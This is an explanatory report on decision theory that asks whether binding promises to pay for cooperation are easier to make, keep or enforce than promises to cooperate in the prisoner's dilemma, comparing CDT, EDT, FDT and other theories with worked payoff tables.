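# Committing to pay for cooperation and committing to cooperate: is one easier than the other?

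## The question and the game used to answer it

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. One way out is commitment, a choice made before play that the other player can observe and that removes or penalizes some of the committing player's later options. A player might commit to an action in the game ("I will cooperate") or to a payment that makes cooperation worth the other player's while ("I will give you 2 if you cooperate"). Either kind of commitment can lead to mutual cooperation, and it is not obvious that one is easier than the other.

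The question came up on LessWrong, a discussion site where decision theory is a common topic, in the comments on the post "What should superrational players do in asymmetric games?". The site's *Game Theory* index page lists the post under the user name badger and dates it 24 January 2014. One commenter thought cash payments would easily solve the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Each player would offer the other a fee for cooperating, both would cooperate and pay, and the fees would cancel.

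badger disagreed. A promise of cash changes nothing by itself, because a player who expects the other to cooperate and pay does best to collect the money and hand over none of its own. So the players have to commit to the payments. And if they can do that, badger asked, why wouldn't they just commit to cooperating and leave the money out of it? On decision-theoretic grounds alone badger saw no reason for one to be easier than the other, but granted that outside devices such as escrow, where a third party or a program holds the money, do rely on cash. The post was about which payoffs players should commit to in lopsided games, however they manage the committing, so badger took the matter no further.

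### The standard game

The dilemma takes its name from a story about two arrested bank robbers. In the version in LessWrong's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each faces a year in prison and can take a year off his own sentence by betraying the other, which adds two years to the other's sentence. If both stay silent, they serve a year each, and if both betray, they serve two years each. If only one betrays, he goes free and his partner serves three years.

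Prisoners can't transfer prison years to each other, so an economic version of the game suits a question about payments better. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) describes two people who can each contribute one unit of a public good, meaning something both enjoy no matter who pays for it. The first unit is worth 4 to each person, a second is worth another 3, and contributing costs the contributor 5. A lone contributor therefore gets 4 − 5 = −1, while the other person gets 4. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

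Write C (cooperate) for contributing and D (defect) for not contributing; Jackson and Wilkie, in their draft of July 2002, write N instead of D. Call the row player Alice and the column player Bob, and put Alice's payoff first. This is the standard game:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Alice plays D | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Alice and Bob play the game once, choose at the same time, and both know the whole table. The numbers include everything either of them cares about, so if Alice would feel bad about defecting, the 4 already accounts for that. The numbers are also in units of something like money, which both value equally and can transfer to each other one for one. Economists call this assumption transferable utility. Jackson and Wilkie also make it, and say it would be interesting to study what happens when goods pass between players at different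 rates.

A player's best response is the action that gives them the most, holding fixed what the other player does. If Bob cooperates, Alice gets 2 from C and 4 from D. If Bob defects, she gets −1 from C and 0 from D. D is her best response in both cases, so it is strictly dominant, meaning that it is better than the alternative whatever the other player does. Bob faces the same payoffs, so D is strictly dominant for him too. An action is weakly dominant if it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better, and the difference between strict and weak dominance matters below.

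A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. The only equilibrium here is (D,D). From (C,C), either player can switch to D and raise its payoff from 2 to 4. From (C,D), Alice can switch to D and raise hers from −1 to 0, and Bob can do the same from (D,C). Each player therefore gets 0 in equilibrium, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. The total payoff is 4 at (C,C), 3 when only one player cooperates, and 0 at (D,D). With transferable utility, the efficient outcome is the one with the largest total, which is (C,C).

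People in laboratory experiments don't do much better than the theory predicts. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) describe mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as rather rare, citing surveys of experiments from 1965 to 1988.

### Binding an action and binding a payment

In ordinary talk, "commitment" covers anything from a signed contract to a New Year's resolution. Decision theorists tend to be stricter. For the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, committing to an act means binding your future self, in effect making it an automaton that no longer decides anything. The definition at the top is a bit wider because it also counts penalties. A player who will lose 10 by defecting still has a decision to make, though an easy one. A resolution, however sincere, doesn't count unless the player is bound to it or penalized for breaking it. One disagreement is over whether some players can rely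 on bare resolutions anyway.

A direct commitment binds the player's own action. It can be unconditional ("I will cooperate") or conditional. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, treats conditional commitment as the known solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player commits to cooperate if and only if the other does so too. The condition protects the player who commits, because they will defect if their partner does. Two conditions that refer to each other look circular, and how to make them work is the subject of the literature on program equilibrium, where players submit programs that can read one another before acting.

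A conditional transfer is a payment from one player to another whose amount depends on the actions taken in the game. Jackson and Wilkie give as examples public radio fundraisers, where one donor promises to match whatever others give, and employers who match their employees' gifts to charity.

The two kinds of commitment overlap somewhat. Suppose Alice promises to pay Bob 3 if she herself defects. This is formally a transfer, but it changes only her own incentives. If Bob cooperates, D now brings her 4 − 3 = 1 and C brings 2; if Bob defects, D brings −3 and C brings −1. C is therefore dominant for her. Jackson and Wilkie describe promises like this as a way of posting a bond or committing oneself to an action. They add that a court might refuse to enforce one because Bob has done nothing in return (lawyers would say the promise lacks consideration), though a promise that varies slightly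 with Bob's action would have nearly the same effect. Since a bond is really a direct commitment made with money, the contrast worth studying is between binding your own action and promising to pay for somebody else's.

### What mutual promises of 2 do to the game

At (C,C), Bob would gain 2 by switching to D, while Alice's payoff would fall from 2 to −1, a loss of 3. Alice would therefore pay up to 3 to keep Bob cooperating, but she has no reason to offer more than 2, since that is enough to make cooperating worth his while. The same reasoning applies to Bob's offer to Alice.

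Jackson and Wilkie connect this reasoning with Coase (1960), the source of the idea that people with clear property rights and costless bargaining will sign contracts that lead to an efficient outcome. They credit Guttman (1978) with first seeing that matching promises could produce such an outcome in games like this one. The LessWrong commenter's fix uses the same idea but leaves out the arithmetic.

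Suppose, then, that both promises are binding, and each player pays the other 2 if the other cooperates. When both cooperate, both pay and the payments cancel. When Alice cooperates and Bob defects, Bob owes her 2 and she owes him nothing, so she ends with −1 + 2 = 1 and he ends with 4 − 2 = 2. The new table is:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Alice plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

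If Bob cooperates, Alice now gets 2 whatever she does. If he defects, she gets 1 from C and 0 from D. C is now weakly dominant for both players, and (C,C) is a Nash equilibrium.

With promises of 2, (C,D) is also an equilibrium. Bob gets 2 whether he cooperates or defects, and Alice would drop from 1 to 0 by defecting, so neither gains by switching. By symmetry, (D,C) is an equilibrium too. Slightly larger promises eliminate both. If each player promises 2.5, Alice gets 2 from C and 1.5 from D when Bob cooperates, and 1.5 from C and 0 from D when he defects. The same holds for Bob, so cooperation is strictly dominant. Promises of exactly 2 are the smallest that work, but they rely on players choosing C when indifferent.

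The condition attached to the payment matters as much as its size. Alice owes Bob for his cooperation even when she has defected herself. That is what takes the profit out of defecting: she enjoys her 4, pays out 2 and receives no fee. Now suppose the players had promised to pay only if *both* cooperate. The two fees would then fall due in a single cell, (C,C), where they cancel, and the other three cells would stay as they were. Alice and Bob would be back in the original dilemma with perfectly binding contracts in their pockets. (badger's illustration in the thread was a payment of $100 due if and only if both cooperate. If both players offered it, it would do nothing, enforced or not.)

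The analysis so far takes the promises as given. Jackson and Wilkie show that Alice would not choose to promise 2 if she knew that Bob had already promised her 2, because a different promise would serve her better.

### What happens when nothing enforces the promises

Now take away the word "binding". The players make their promises, then act, and then pay or don't pay. Work backwards from the end.

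Suppose both have cooperated. Alice owes Bob 2, the game is over, and nothing that happens later depends on whether she pays. Paying costs her 2 and gets her nothing, so she defaults, meaning she breaks her promise to pay after the other player has acted. If Bob is honest and pays anyway, she finishes with 4 and he finishes with 0, the same as he would have had from mutual defection. But Bob has the same reason not to pay. When they choose between C and D, both players therefore know that no money will arrive whatever they do, so they face the standard game, in which D is dominant. Defecting and then paying nothing is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium behaviour, meaning the only plan that remains an equilibrium from every stage onward, whatever the players promised at the start.

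The same argument has long been familiar from dilemmas that players repeat a fixed number of times. In a 100-round game described on LessWrong, both players defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the 99th, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An unenforced payment acts as an extra final round, in which the payer has no reason to pay.

The argument assumes that Alice decides whether to pay when the payment falls due, and that she considers only what paying will cause from then on. Not everyone accepts this assumption. Douglas Hofstadter, whose idea of "superrationality" prompted badger's post, argued that two rational players in the same position must reach the same conclusion and should choose with that in mind, which favours cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. If that argument works for C and D, it could perhaps work for paying and defaulting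 too. This is probably the sort of thing badger meant by decision-theoretic grounds: any reasoning that lets a player trust itself to pay should also let it trust itself to cooperate, which would make the payment unnecessary.

### Three senses of "easier"

On the standard reasoning, an unenforced promise to cooperate is no more effective than an unenforced promise to pay 2, because D remains dominant after either one. If both players make fully binding promises to cooperate, the result is (2,2). Fully binding promises to pay lead to the same result, provided the players break ties the right way. The two kinds of commitment therefore look equally good both without enforcement and with full enforcement, so badger's puzzle remains. Getting further requires asking what "easier" means.

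The question could also be whether one promise is easier to keep than the other without any help. A player who has promised to cooperate is tempted to cheat before it knows what the other player will do, while a player who has promised to pay is tempted after the other has cooperated. Whether this difference in timing matters is a question about how agents reason, and badger's "no reason" is an answer to it.

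"Easier" could also mean that a promise requires less of an outside enforcer. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a court can observe what the players did. They mention reputation, a bond with a third party and legal contracts as ways to make payments binding, but don't model any of them. That is fine for most purposes in their paper. But to make Alice pay for Bob's cooperation, an enforcer has to learn what Bob did and get hold of some of Alice's money, whereas to make Alice cooperate, an enforcer needs control over what she does or over something she would hate to lose. badger's remark about escrow concerns this sense of "easier".

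"Easier" could also mean that a player has more reason to make the commitment because they gain more from it. A promise may be easy to keep and enforce but still not be worth making. Jackson and Wilkie are most useful here because they assume that every promise is binding and ask only which promises a self-interested player would make.

The answers may not agree. A player that always keeps its word finds both kinds of promise equally easy to keep, but might still earn much more from one than from the other. Two unscrupulous players with a good escrow service can easily commit to payments, but can commit to actions only by depositing money that they lose if they defect. So even if badger is right that decision theory favors neither promise, the choice between them could still make a large difference.

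## Keeping a promise to pay and keeping a promise to cooperate, with no enforcer

We can test badger's claim that decision theory alone favours neither commitment by asking whether Alice would keep her word without courts, deposits or later dealings in which a bad reputation could hurt her. She breaks both promises under the textbook theory of rational choice. She keeps at least one under several rival theories, but which promises she keeps depends on the theory.

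### Two temptations of the same size

We can treat the payment as one more move, made after both players have chosen between C and D. If Alice promised to cooperate and Bob cooperates, she gains 4 − 2 = 2 by defecting. If she instead promised to pay him 2 for cooperating and he has cooperated, she gains 2 by keeping the money. The two gains are equal because the smallest fee that works must match what Bob could gain by defecting, and the game is symmetric, so Alice could gain the same amount by defecting. A larger fee, such as the 2.5 that made cooperation strictly dominant, gives her more to gain by not paying.

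When both players promise fees, the second temptation doesn't pile up on top of the first. Suppose Bob cooperates and honours his own promise to pay 2 for her cooperation. Alice's final payoff is then:

| | Alice pays what she owes | Alice keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 2 | 4 |
| Alice plays D | 2 | 4 |

Her action makes no difference to her. All of the temptation now sits in the payment.

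The two temptations do differ in other ways. If Alice defects while Bob cooperates, she gains 2 and he loses 3, so the total falls from 4 to 3. If she defaults on a payment, he loses what she gains, so the total stays at 4. She also chooses whether to cooperate before she knows Bob's choice, but normally chooses whether to pay after she knows it.

Neither difference matters under causal decision theory (CDT), on which an agent picks the act with the best expected causal consequences. The earlier backward induction, in which both players defect if payments are unenforced, assumes CDT. Alice's promise to cooperate fails because her choice has no effect on Bob's, and her promise to pay fails because Bob has already chosen by the time she would pay. A CDT agent that can't bind itself therefore breaks both promises, and anyone who knows what kind of agent it is will ignore both, so badger is right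 about such agents.

### The hitchhiker and the twins

Decision theorists have two stock problems that line up rather well with the two promises.

The first is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a lift into the city if she agrees to visit a cash machine there and hand over $1,000. The driver can't enforce this but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. The question is whether she should pay once she is in the city. The Alignment Forum's page *Parfit's Hitchhiker* describes the problem as one in which the sacrifice comes after the benefit. In this report's terms, the lift is cooperation and the $1,000 is a conditional transfer without an enforcer.

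The second problem is the prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms and can't communicate, but each knows that the other will reason from the same considerations to the same conclusion. Alice must decide whether to cooperate, which here means taking an action rather than paying money.

CDT recommends the selfish choice in both cases. Alice gets more by defecting whatever her twin does, so the twins both defect and get 0 each. Once the hitchhiker has arrived, she has nothing further to gain by paying. She could foresee this in the desert, so she couldn't honestly say that she would pay, and the driver would most likely leave her there.

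An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything she has already observed. In the twin case, she cooperates because cooperating is news that her twin has cooperated too, so C brings 2 and D brings 0. In the city, she already knows that she survived, so paying the driver would only be news that she is $1,000 poorer, and she refuses.

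Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would bring the best result. They compare this to two calculators working on the same sum at opposite ends of the earth. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other stays as it was. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in a philosophy journal, defends a theory built on it. An FDT agent cooperates with her twin because the same procedure settles both choices. She also pays the driver, because the driver's prediction depended on what that procedure would do in the city.

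An FDT agent thus has two separate routes to keeping a promise, which correspond to what *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls twin dilemmas and predictive dilemmas. Agents in a twin dilemma use similar procedures. In a predictive dilemma, the predictor may use a quite different procedure, but it takes the other agent's procedure as an input. The paper compares this to the everyday practice of judging people by their reputation.

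Updateless decision theory (UDT) is closely related to FDT. A UDT agent chooses a policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and judges it by the probabilities she held before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that the version of FDT they prefer also chooses policies. If the driver recognizes both truths and lies with 99% accuracy, a hitchhiker who will pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who won't can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

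The same method shows how accurately Bob would have to predict Alice in the standard game. Suppose he moves first, cooperates only if he expects her to keep her promise to answer C with C, and predicts correctly with probability *p*. If her policy is to keep the promise, she gets 2 when he trusts her and 0 when he doesn't, an average of 2*p*. If her policy is to break it, she gets 4 when he is fooled and 0 otherwise, an average of 4(1 − *p*). Keeping the promise is better if *p* is above 2/3.

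Now suppose she promises to pay Bob 2 for cooperating but promises nothing about her own action. When he plays C, she plays D, collects 4 and owes him 2. Bob ends up with −1 + 2 = 1, which is still better than the 0 he would get from mutual defection. She again gets 2*p* on average if she keeps her word and 4(1 − *p*) if she breaks it. The threshold is therefore still 2/3, so neither promise is harder than the other for a UDT agent facing a predictor.

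### Is it the payment, or the order of moves?

For an EDT agent, a promise to pay looks harder to keep than a promise to cooperate. But the two standard problems also differ in what the agent knows when it chooses. The hitchhiker already knows he has been rescued when he decides whether to pay, while the twin has to choose without knowing what the other twin chose.

To separate the kind of promise from the order of moves, suppose Bob moves first in the prisoner's dilemma and Alice sees that he has cooperated. D now brings her 4 and C brings her 2, and her choice is no longer evidence about anything she doesn't know. As an EDT agent, she defects, even if she would have cooperated had they chosen at the same time. So a promise to cooperate is just as hard to keep as a promise to pay if the player who made it moves second.

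Suppose Alice has to decide about the payment before she learns what Bob did, for example by choosing whether to leave an instruction to pay him 2 if he cooperated. If Bob's choice depended on predicting hers, then leaving the instruction is evidence that he cooperated, and she leaves it whenever *p* is above 2/3. Yudkowsky and Soares observe something similar in a puzzle they consider equivalent to the hitchhiker. A predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box only if it predicts that the agent will leave behind a further thousand when she sees the million. An EDT agent would take the thousand, so she finds the big box empty. She would pay for a blindfold, because she would leave the thousand if she couldn't see the million.

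So EDT fails because of the observation, but payment usually involves one. A fee for Bob's cooperation comes due once somebody knows whether he cooperated, whereas players in the standard game choose C or D before they know what the other player chose. Alice could leave her payment instruction early, but if she can't withdraw it, it is a small binding device, and if she can, she still has to decide whether to pay after learning what Bob did. In the ordinary case, then, badger's claim fails for EDT, and direct cooperation is the easier promise to keep.

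A more sophisticated theory will not always find cooperation at least as easy as payment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) separates two questions that the theories' names don't distinguish. The first is whether causal or evidential connections between an agent's act and the world should count. The second is whether she should choose from her current position or act as she would have bound herself to act earlier. The post recommends the latter policy, which it calls "the great commitment", and presents it as compatible with different answers to the first question.

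A causal reasoner who has made the great commitment pays the driver, because binding herself to pay before the driver looked her over would have caused the driver to take her along. But she still defects against her twin if the twin is causally independent of her, because binding herself to cooperate wouldn't have affected what the twin did. The ordinary EDT agent does the opposite: she cooperates with the twin but doesn't pay the driver. An agent can therefore keep either promise without keeping the other, depending on what she thinks her choice influences and when she thinks of herself as choosing.

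### Twins who owe each other 2

So far only one player has owed anything. The original suggestion on LessWrong was that both would, so suppose that Alice and Bob are twins, that each has promised the other 2 for cooperating, and that both have cooperated. Each now decides whether to pay, without seeing what the other decides:

| | Bob pays | Bob keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Alice keeps | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

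As in a prisoner's dilemma, keeping the money is strictly dominant for both players. But players in a prisoner's dilemma both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here they are indifferent between both paying and both keeping, because the payments cancel if both pay. The two players' payoffs add up to 4 in every cell.

Exact twins always end up in one of the two cells where each has 2, so EDT and FDT agents are indifferent at this stage between paying and keeping the fee. This doesn't undermine cooperation, because exact twins would have cooperated in the base game without any fees. But it does mean that their similarity gives them a reason to cooperate without giving them a reason to pay.

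If the twins are slightly imperfect, Alice is no longer indifferent between paying and keeping the payment, and she prefers to keep it. Let *s* be the probability that Bob's choice matches hers, whichever choice she makes. In the base game, cooperating is worth 2*s* − (1 − *s*) = 3*s* − 1 to her and defecting is worth 4(1 − *s*), so an EDT agent cooperates if *s* is above 5/7 (about 0.71). At the payment stage, paying is worth 2*s* and keeping is worth 2*s* + 4(1 − *s*) = 4 − 2*s*, so keeping is better for every *s* below 1. At *s* = 0.9, for example, Alice expects 1.7 from cooperating and 0.4 from defecting, then 1.8 from paying and 2.2 from keeping. She therefore cooperates but doesn't pay, even though this time she hasn't seen what Bob is doing with his own debt.

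An FDT agent also doesn't pay if the other player's cooperation never depended on the fee. But suppose Alice is an FDT agent and Bob is a CDT agent who cooperates only because he has correctly predicted that she will pay him. Alice then pays, because her policy of paying is what led Bob to cooperate.

Hofstadter's superrationality, which assumes that players in the same position reach the same conclusion, has the same gap. It favours cooperating over defecting, but gives no reason to prefer "cooperate and pay" to "cooperate and keep", because both leave each player with 2. If only Alice has promised a fee, she and Bob aren't in the same position, so an argument from symmetry doesn't directly apply.

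Concern for the other player produces a similar pattern. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that twins can cooperate without a new decision theory, because someone designing a successful agent could build a CDT agent that cares about others. In his example, a prisoner who cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own does best by staying silent.

Suppose the payoffs in the standard game are amounts of money, and Alice values each unit that goes to Bob at *w* units of her own. If Bob cooperates, C is worth 2 + 2*w* to her and D is worth 4 − *w*, so she prefers C if *w* is above 2/3. If he defects, C is worth −1 + 4*w* and D is worth 0, so she prefers C if *w* is above 1/4. A person who cares about Bob three quarters as much as about herself therefore cooperates whatever he does. But she won't pay him 2, because she would be giving up 2 for a benefit she values at 1.5.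 She would pay him out of altruism only if she valued his money more than her own.

Cooperation creates value, while payment only transfers it. Similarity and altruism work through the value created, so they help Alice keep a promise to cooperate but not a promise to pay. A direct dislike of breaking her word would help with both. If guilt from lying would lower her utility by more than 2, she keeps either promise.

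### The case against paying afterwards

The verdicts of FDT are controversial, and some of the objections fall more heavily on one promise than on the other.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff, she should choose the act with the highest payoff. This rules out paying the driver, because the hitchhiker knows she is in the city and that paying will cost her $1,000. The principle doesn't apply to the twin problem, because Alice doesn't know what her twin will do.

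MacAskill illustrates the objection with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes such mistakes once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. No one else is left for the agent to influence. On FDT the agent should take Left, because an agent whose procedure outputs "Left" almost always finds no bomb there and saves $100. MacAskill finds this absurd, and the same reasoning leads the hitchhiker to pay.

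Abram Demski defends UDT's verdict in the comments. UDT ranks policies by their expected value before the agent sees anything, and by that measure taking Left almost certainly saves $100 at negligible risk. He adds that nobody should pose a decision problem without a definite account of how agents come to be in it. The hitchhiker problem has such an account, since people who wouldn't pay mostly never reach the city. The two sides disagree about whether one should still care about this *after* reaching the city, and it is hard to see what further argument could settle it.

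Schwarz objects to keeping either promise. He calls FDT's recommendation in the twin case "insane", along with its advice to refuse a blackmailer who wants only a dollar to keep a ruinous secret, though he concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. He is more interested in the claim that FDT agents do better, which he thinks depends on how one measures success. Of two people already in the city, the one who doesn't pay is $1,000 richer, but of two people setting out across the desert, the one who would pay is far more likely to survive.

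FDT also has a problem of definition that affects both promises. MacAskill argues that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It could be computing something different, or the same thing in a different notation. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether Bob is Alice's twin. A good prediction also doesn't have to come from a model of her reasoning. For example, Scots might tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English two, so a predictor could rely only on where the agent comes from. If Bob trusts Alice because she is Scottish, FDT on its most natural reading gives her no reason to cooperate or to pay, since his trust doesn't depend on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out which things depend on an agent's procedure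 as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

MacAskill prefers to apply CDT to everything an agent might evaluate, including her character as well as her acts. On this view, defecting is the right act, but it may still be right to be the sort of person who cooperates, if other people can tell what sort of person she is. He says the same about the hitchhiker, for whom paying is an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. This treats both promises the same way, but it leaves open how an agent could keep the disposition when acting on it is a mistake.

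### Dispositions, plans and intentions

Philosophers worked on that last problem long before FDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) classes it as a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve an agent well but the series as a whole serves her badly. Unenforced promises that unravel into mutual defection are an example.

David Gauthier's answer, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), was constrained maximization. A straightforward maximizer does whatever serves her best at the time. A constrained maximizer is disposed to cooperate, but only with people she recognizes as having the same disposition. Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire this disposition because those who have it benefit from cooperating with each other.

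Whether a constrained disposition pays depends on how well people recognize each other. Suppose half the population is constrained and the other half are straightforward maximizers. Two constrained people recognize each other 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one 20% of the time. If people meet at random in the standard game, a constrained player averages 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.7, and a straightforward one averages 0.5 × 0.2 × 4 = 0.4. If straightforward players fool constrained ones 40% of the time, the averages become 0.6 and 0.8, and the constrained disposition no longer pays. It also doesn't benefit someone who is the only one to have it. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, concludes that Gauthier's argument can be read as applying only to a single actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers,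 and not to rational actors who all choose their dispositions strategically.

A more basic objection, from MacIntosh (1989) in *Two Gauthiers?*, is that Alice's reason for acquiring the disposition is also a reason to drop it once it has induced Bob to cooperate, as happens when she moves second. At that point she would do better as a straightforward maximizer, so she should become one if she can.

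One reply is that the disposition is permanent. Otherwise it would have given Bob no assurance, so Alice had good reason to want a permanent one. MacIntosh accepts this but thinks it shows only that she was glad to be forced, not that the forced act was rational or voluntary. A person who found a way out would have every reason to take it. MacIntosh favours the reading that Alice changes her preferences and comes to value cooperating with people who share that preference. Keeping her word is then both rational and voluntary. But she no longer constrains herself, since she is doing what she most wants, and the payoffs in the standard game no longer match her preferences.

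Under constrained maximization, a promise to cooperate is not inherently easier to keep than a promise to pay. MacIntosh's objection affects promises to pay more often, because it applies whenever the other player has finished acting. That is always the case with an ordinary promise to pay, but only sometimes with a promise to cooperate.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice does not appeal to dispositions. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even when she would choose differently if she considered only the future. The obvious objection is that if Alice now prefers 4 to 2, her earlier plan to end up with 2 gives her no reason to choose it.

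McClennen replies by comparing whole ways of choosing. If Alice reconsiders at every stage, she and Bob can both foresee that she won't pay, so she gets 0. If she is resolute, she gets 2. Even the later Alice, who has to hand over the money, is better off than if she had never been resolute. She would be better off still with 4, but no plan that Bob could foresee would have given her that. The reply works for both a plan to pay and a plan to cooperate, as long as Bob cooperated because of the plan. If he would have cooperated anyway, or defected anyway, Alice gains nothing by being resolute.

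It also assumes that Alice *can* form such a plan, which Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983) calls into question. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and the recipient can keep it without drinking the toxin. Once the money has arrived, there is no reason to drink, and a person who knows this at midnight seems unable to intend to do it.

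A promise to pay Bob is like the toxin case if he can read Alice's intentions. He cooperates because she intends to pay, so she already has the benefit when payment is due. If she can't sincerely intend to pay, she has no resolution to keep. Gauthier later argued that forming such an intention and acting on it can both be rational if the whole plan leaves the agent better off than making no such plan. Drinking the toxin passes this test, and so does paying 2 if the plan leaves Alice with 2 when she would otherwise have had 0. Critics can answer that, in the afternoon, the agent's only options are still to drink or not to drink.

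For a CDT agent, the puzzle arises in the same form for a promise to cooperate. Bob rewards the intention, and she can't causally affect his choice when she makes hers. An EDT agent is again in a different position. If she doesn't know whether the money has arrived, drinking the toxin is evidence that she had the intention and is therefore rich. If she has checked her balance, drinking is only evidence that she'll feel ill. Ordinary promises to cooperate resemble the case where she doesn't know about the money, while ordinary promises to pay resemble the case where she has checked.

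### What a CDT agent would bind itself to

A CDT agent can't rely on any of this, but she may be able to bind herself in advance. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) notes that the usual hitchhiker story rules this out by assuming that she has no psychological act available that would make her pay later. If she had one, she would perform it in the desert.

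However, she would value a precommitment only if it caused something else to go better. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding precommitments. The first would make her take only one box in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in an opaque box if it expects the agent to leave a further thousand behind. The second would make her give up smoking in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a single lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. She eagerly accepts the first offer, as long as it takes effect before the prediction. She rejects the second because giving up smoking wouldn't remove the lesion.

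Timing matters for the same reason. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, expects a CDT agent to rewrite itself into a better kind of agent if it can, but notes that this doesn't help if it starts only after the predictor has inspected it. Alice would likewise bind herself to cooperate with a twin before someone copied her, because the copy would inherit the binding. Afterwards she would refuse, because binding herself would no longer affect what the copy does. The hitchhiker would bind herself to pay while the driver was still deciding, but not once she was in the car.

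In the standard game, a CDT agent therefore judges any commitment by how Bob will respond to it. An unconditional commitment to cooperate lowers Alice's payoff from 0 to −1 against an ordinary Bob, whose best response is D whatever she does. A commitment to cooperate is useful only if Bob's choice depends on it, for instance because he too has made a conditional commitment. A commitment to pay Bob enough for cooperating changes his incentives directly, so it can get him to cooperate even if he is a plain CDT agent with no commitments of his own. This advantage of payments comes from their effect on Bob, not from Alice being more likely to keep her word without an enforcer.

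In the table below, a player who promises to pay owes 2 once the other player has cooperated. The numerical thresholds hold only for the standard game.

| Theory | Promise to cooperate | Promise to pay |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, unable to bind itself | Breaks it, however similar or perceptive the other player is | Breaks it, however similar or perceptive the other player is |
| CDT, able to bind itself first | Binds itself only if the other player will learn of it, or inherit it, and cooperate as a result | Binds itself only if the other player has yet to choose, will learn of it, and will cooperate as a result |
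| EDT | Keeps it if both choose at once and similarity is above 5/7; breaks it after seeing the other player's move | Breaks it after seeing the other player cooperate, however good the prediction was |
| FDT and UDT | Keeps it with a close enough twin, or when answering a first mover who cooperated on a prediction that is right more than 2/3 of the time | Keeps it if the other player cooperated on a prediction of payment that is right more than 2/3 of the time; exact twins who owe each other are indifferent |
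| Superrationality | Keeps it, assuming that both players reason identically | No verdict: mutual payments cancel, and a one-sided promise breaks the symmetry |
| Constrained maximization | Keeps it with players it recognizes as constrained, if recognition is reliable enough | The same, but always open to the objection that the disposition has done its work |
| Resolute choice | Keeps it if the other player foresaw the plan and cooperated because of it | Keeps it if the other player foresaw the plan and cooperated because of it |

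## What a player gains by binding its own action

From here on, suppose that Alice can't go back on a commitment and that Bob knows what she has committed to before he acts. In the standard game, she gets 0 if nobody commits. Commitments about her own action can leave her with anything from −1 to about 3.3, depending mostly on how much they let her action respond to Bob.

### Binding cooperation outright

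The simplest direct commitment is to bind oneself to cooperate whatever the other player does. If only Alice does this, Bob still defects and she gets −1 instead of 0.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) traces the idea that commitment can benefit a player to Thomas Schelling's work of the 1950s. In a typical case, a player gives an agent irreversible instructions to play a certain strategy on the player's behalf. This helps if the other player's best response to that strategy suits the player who gave the instructions. But D is dominant for Bob, so Alice gains nothing by binding herself to either action.

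Letting both players bind an action at the same time doesn't help either, because they are then playing the standard game one step early. Each wants the other to bind C but would rather not bind C itself. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) conclude more generally that if players can commit only to single actions, the result is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

### Giving up some options

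Bade and colleagues therefore study a looser commitment, in which players rule out some actions and choose freely among the rest. A general does this when he burns a bridge behind his troops, and so does a candidate who promises not to raise taxes by more than a certain percentage. In the model, both players first restrict their own actions, then see each other's restrictions and choose from the actions that remain. An outcome is implementable if a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this two-stage game leads to it. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, works out which payoffs players can reach in games of this kind.

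Ishii (2022), in *Commitment games revisited*, gives a small example in which ruling something out works. With the actions relabelled to match the standard game, it looks like this:

| | Bob plays C | Bob plays D |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays C | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alice plays D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

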